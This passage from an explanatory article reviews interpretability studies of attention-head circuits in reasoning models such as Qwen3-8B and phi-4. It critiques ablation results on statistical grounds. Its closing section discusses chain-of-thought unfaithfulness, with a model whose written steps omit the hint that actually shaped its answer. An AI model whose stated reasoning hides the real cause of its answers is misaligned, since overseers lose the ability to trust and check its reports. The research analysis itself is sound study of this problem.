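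The circuit for AIME 2024 problems had 32 emergent heads after distillation, 34 after supervised fine-tuning, and 19 or 20 after GRPO, depending on the training data. Most of the heads from supervised fine-tuning appeared early and remained. Heads entered and left the circuit throughout GRPO training.

Some of these heads may not be involved in reasoning. The reasoning prompts began with phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the others with phrases such as "To determine the molecular", so the circuit could include heads that only help set the style of the response. The paper also doesn't test whether the heads copy anything, so it doesn't show that they are retrieval heads.

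Ablation gave mixed results. Zeroing about five to ten emergent heads in the smaller distilled model lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 26.6% and on AMC, an easier maths competition, from 66.2% to 59.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, the same kind of ablation raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Zeroing a similar number of heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the smaller model to 0% on every benchmark, so losing a few heads can make it fail completely even if they weren't selected for reasoning. The paper has no control with randomly chosen heads to show how often this happens.

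The researchers also studied Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning ("thinking") switched on and off. They found no heads active only with thinking on. With thinking off, the circuits contained many additional heads. They zeroed a few of these heads or halved their output.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 80.0 | 73.3 | 89.1 | 63.1 | 93.8 |
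| Thinking off | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| Thinking off, heads zeroed | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |
| Thinking off, heads halved | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |

*Thinking Sparks!* suggests that zeroing the heads removes redundant activity and helps the model on hard problems. But each AIME competition has only 30 questions, so the rise from 30.0% to 36.6% means 11 correct answers instead of 9. The standard error of a 30% score on 30 questions is over 8 percentage points. The paper describes averaging over several responses per question, which would reduce the noise, but every AIME score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 30, which is consistent with a single response per question.

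The AMC scores are consistent with a test of 83 questions, so the fall from 67.4% to 61.4% would be five questions, which could also be due to chance. On AIME 2024, halving the heads' output lowered the score by 10 points, while zeroing it raised the score by 6.6 points. This pattern is hard to explain if the heads were simply redundant.

A more informative test allowed up to 64 attempts per AIME 2024 problem. With many attempts, the intact model was more likely than the ablated one to solve a problem at least once. The researchers conclude that the extra heads help the model explore different solutions, but the advantage was small, and they again did not ablate random heads as a control.

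The finding that thinking mode has no heads of its own is more relevant to retrieval. It suggests that a model may write a long trace with largely the same heads it uses for a shorter answer, but with different text available for them to attend to. The evidence is limited to the circuits that the researchers could find from the openings of responses.

### What reading a step shows about the answer

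Blocking a sentence changes the model's predictions for later ones, and deleting the steps that a solution attends to makes the problem harder to solve. At least some written steps therefore affect what these models do next. Others may not, since Bogdan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers deleted or rewrote many sentences of a chain of thought with little effect on accuracy.

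A model can also reach a correct answer without relying on the reasoning steps it writes. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers disabled heads that the model phi-4 uses for logical reasoning. Its responses still looked like arguments, and it got 44.6% of PrOntoQA puzzles right, but mainly by guessing after an incorrect chain of reasoning.

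Even when the model uses a step, the step may not state the full cause of the answer. Suppose a question includes a hint that the answer is 19, and the hint leads the model to write a calculation that ends in 19, which it then uses to answer. Blocking attention to the calculation would change the answer, so the test would correctly show that the model used its written steps. But the hint that shaped those steps wouldn't appear in them. Bogdan and colleagues warn, citing other work, that we can't rely on a model's written reasoning to be faithful to the process inside it.

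The hexadecimal problem contains a milder case. The best explanation of why the answer is 19 and not 20 is that the leading zero doesn't count. This explanation appears in sentence 66, but the model had already calculated 19 by another method in sentence 41. The explanation may have helped the model settle on 19, since it kept comparing the two answers for several more sentences, but it can't be how the model first reached 19.
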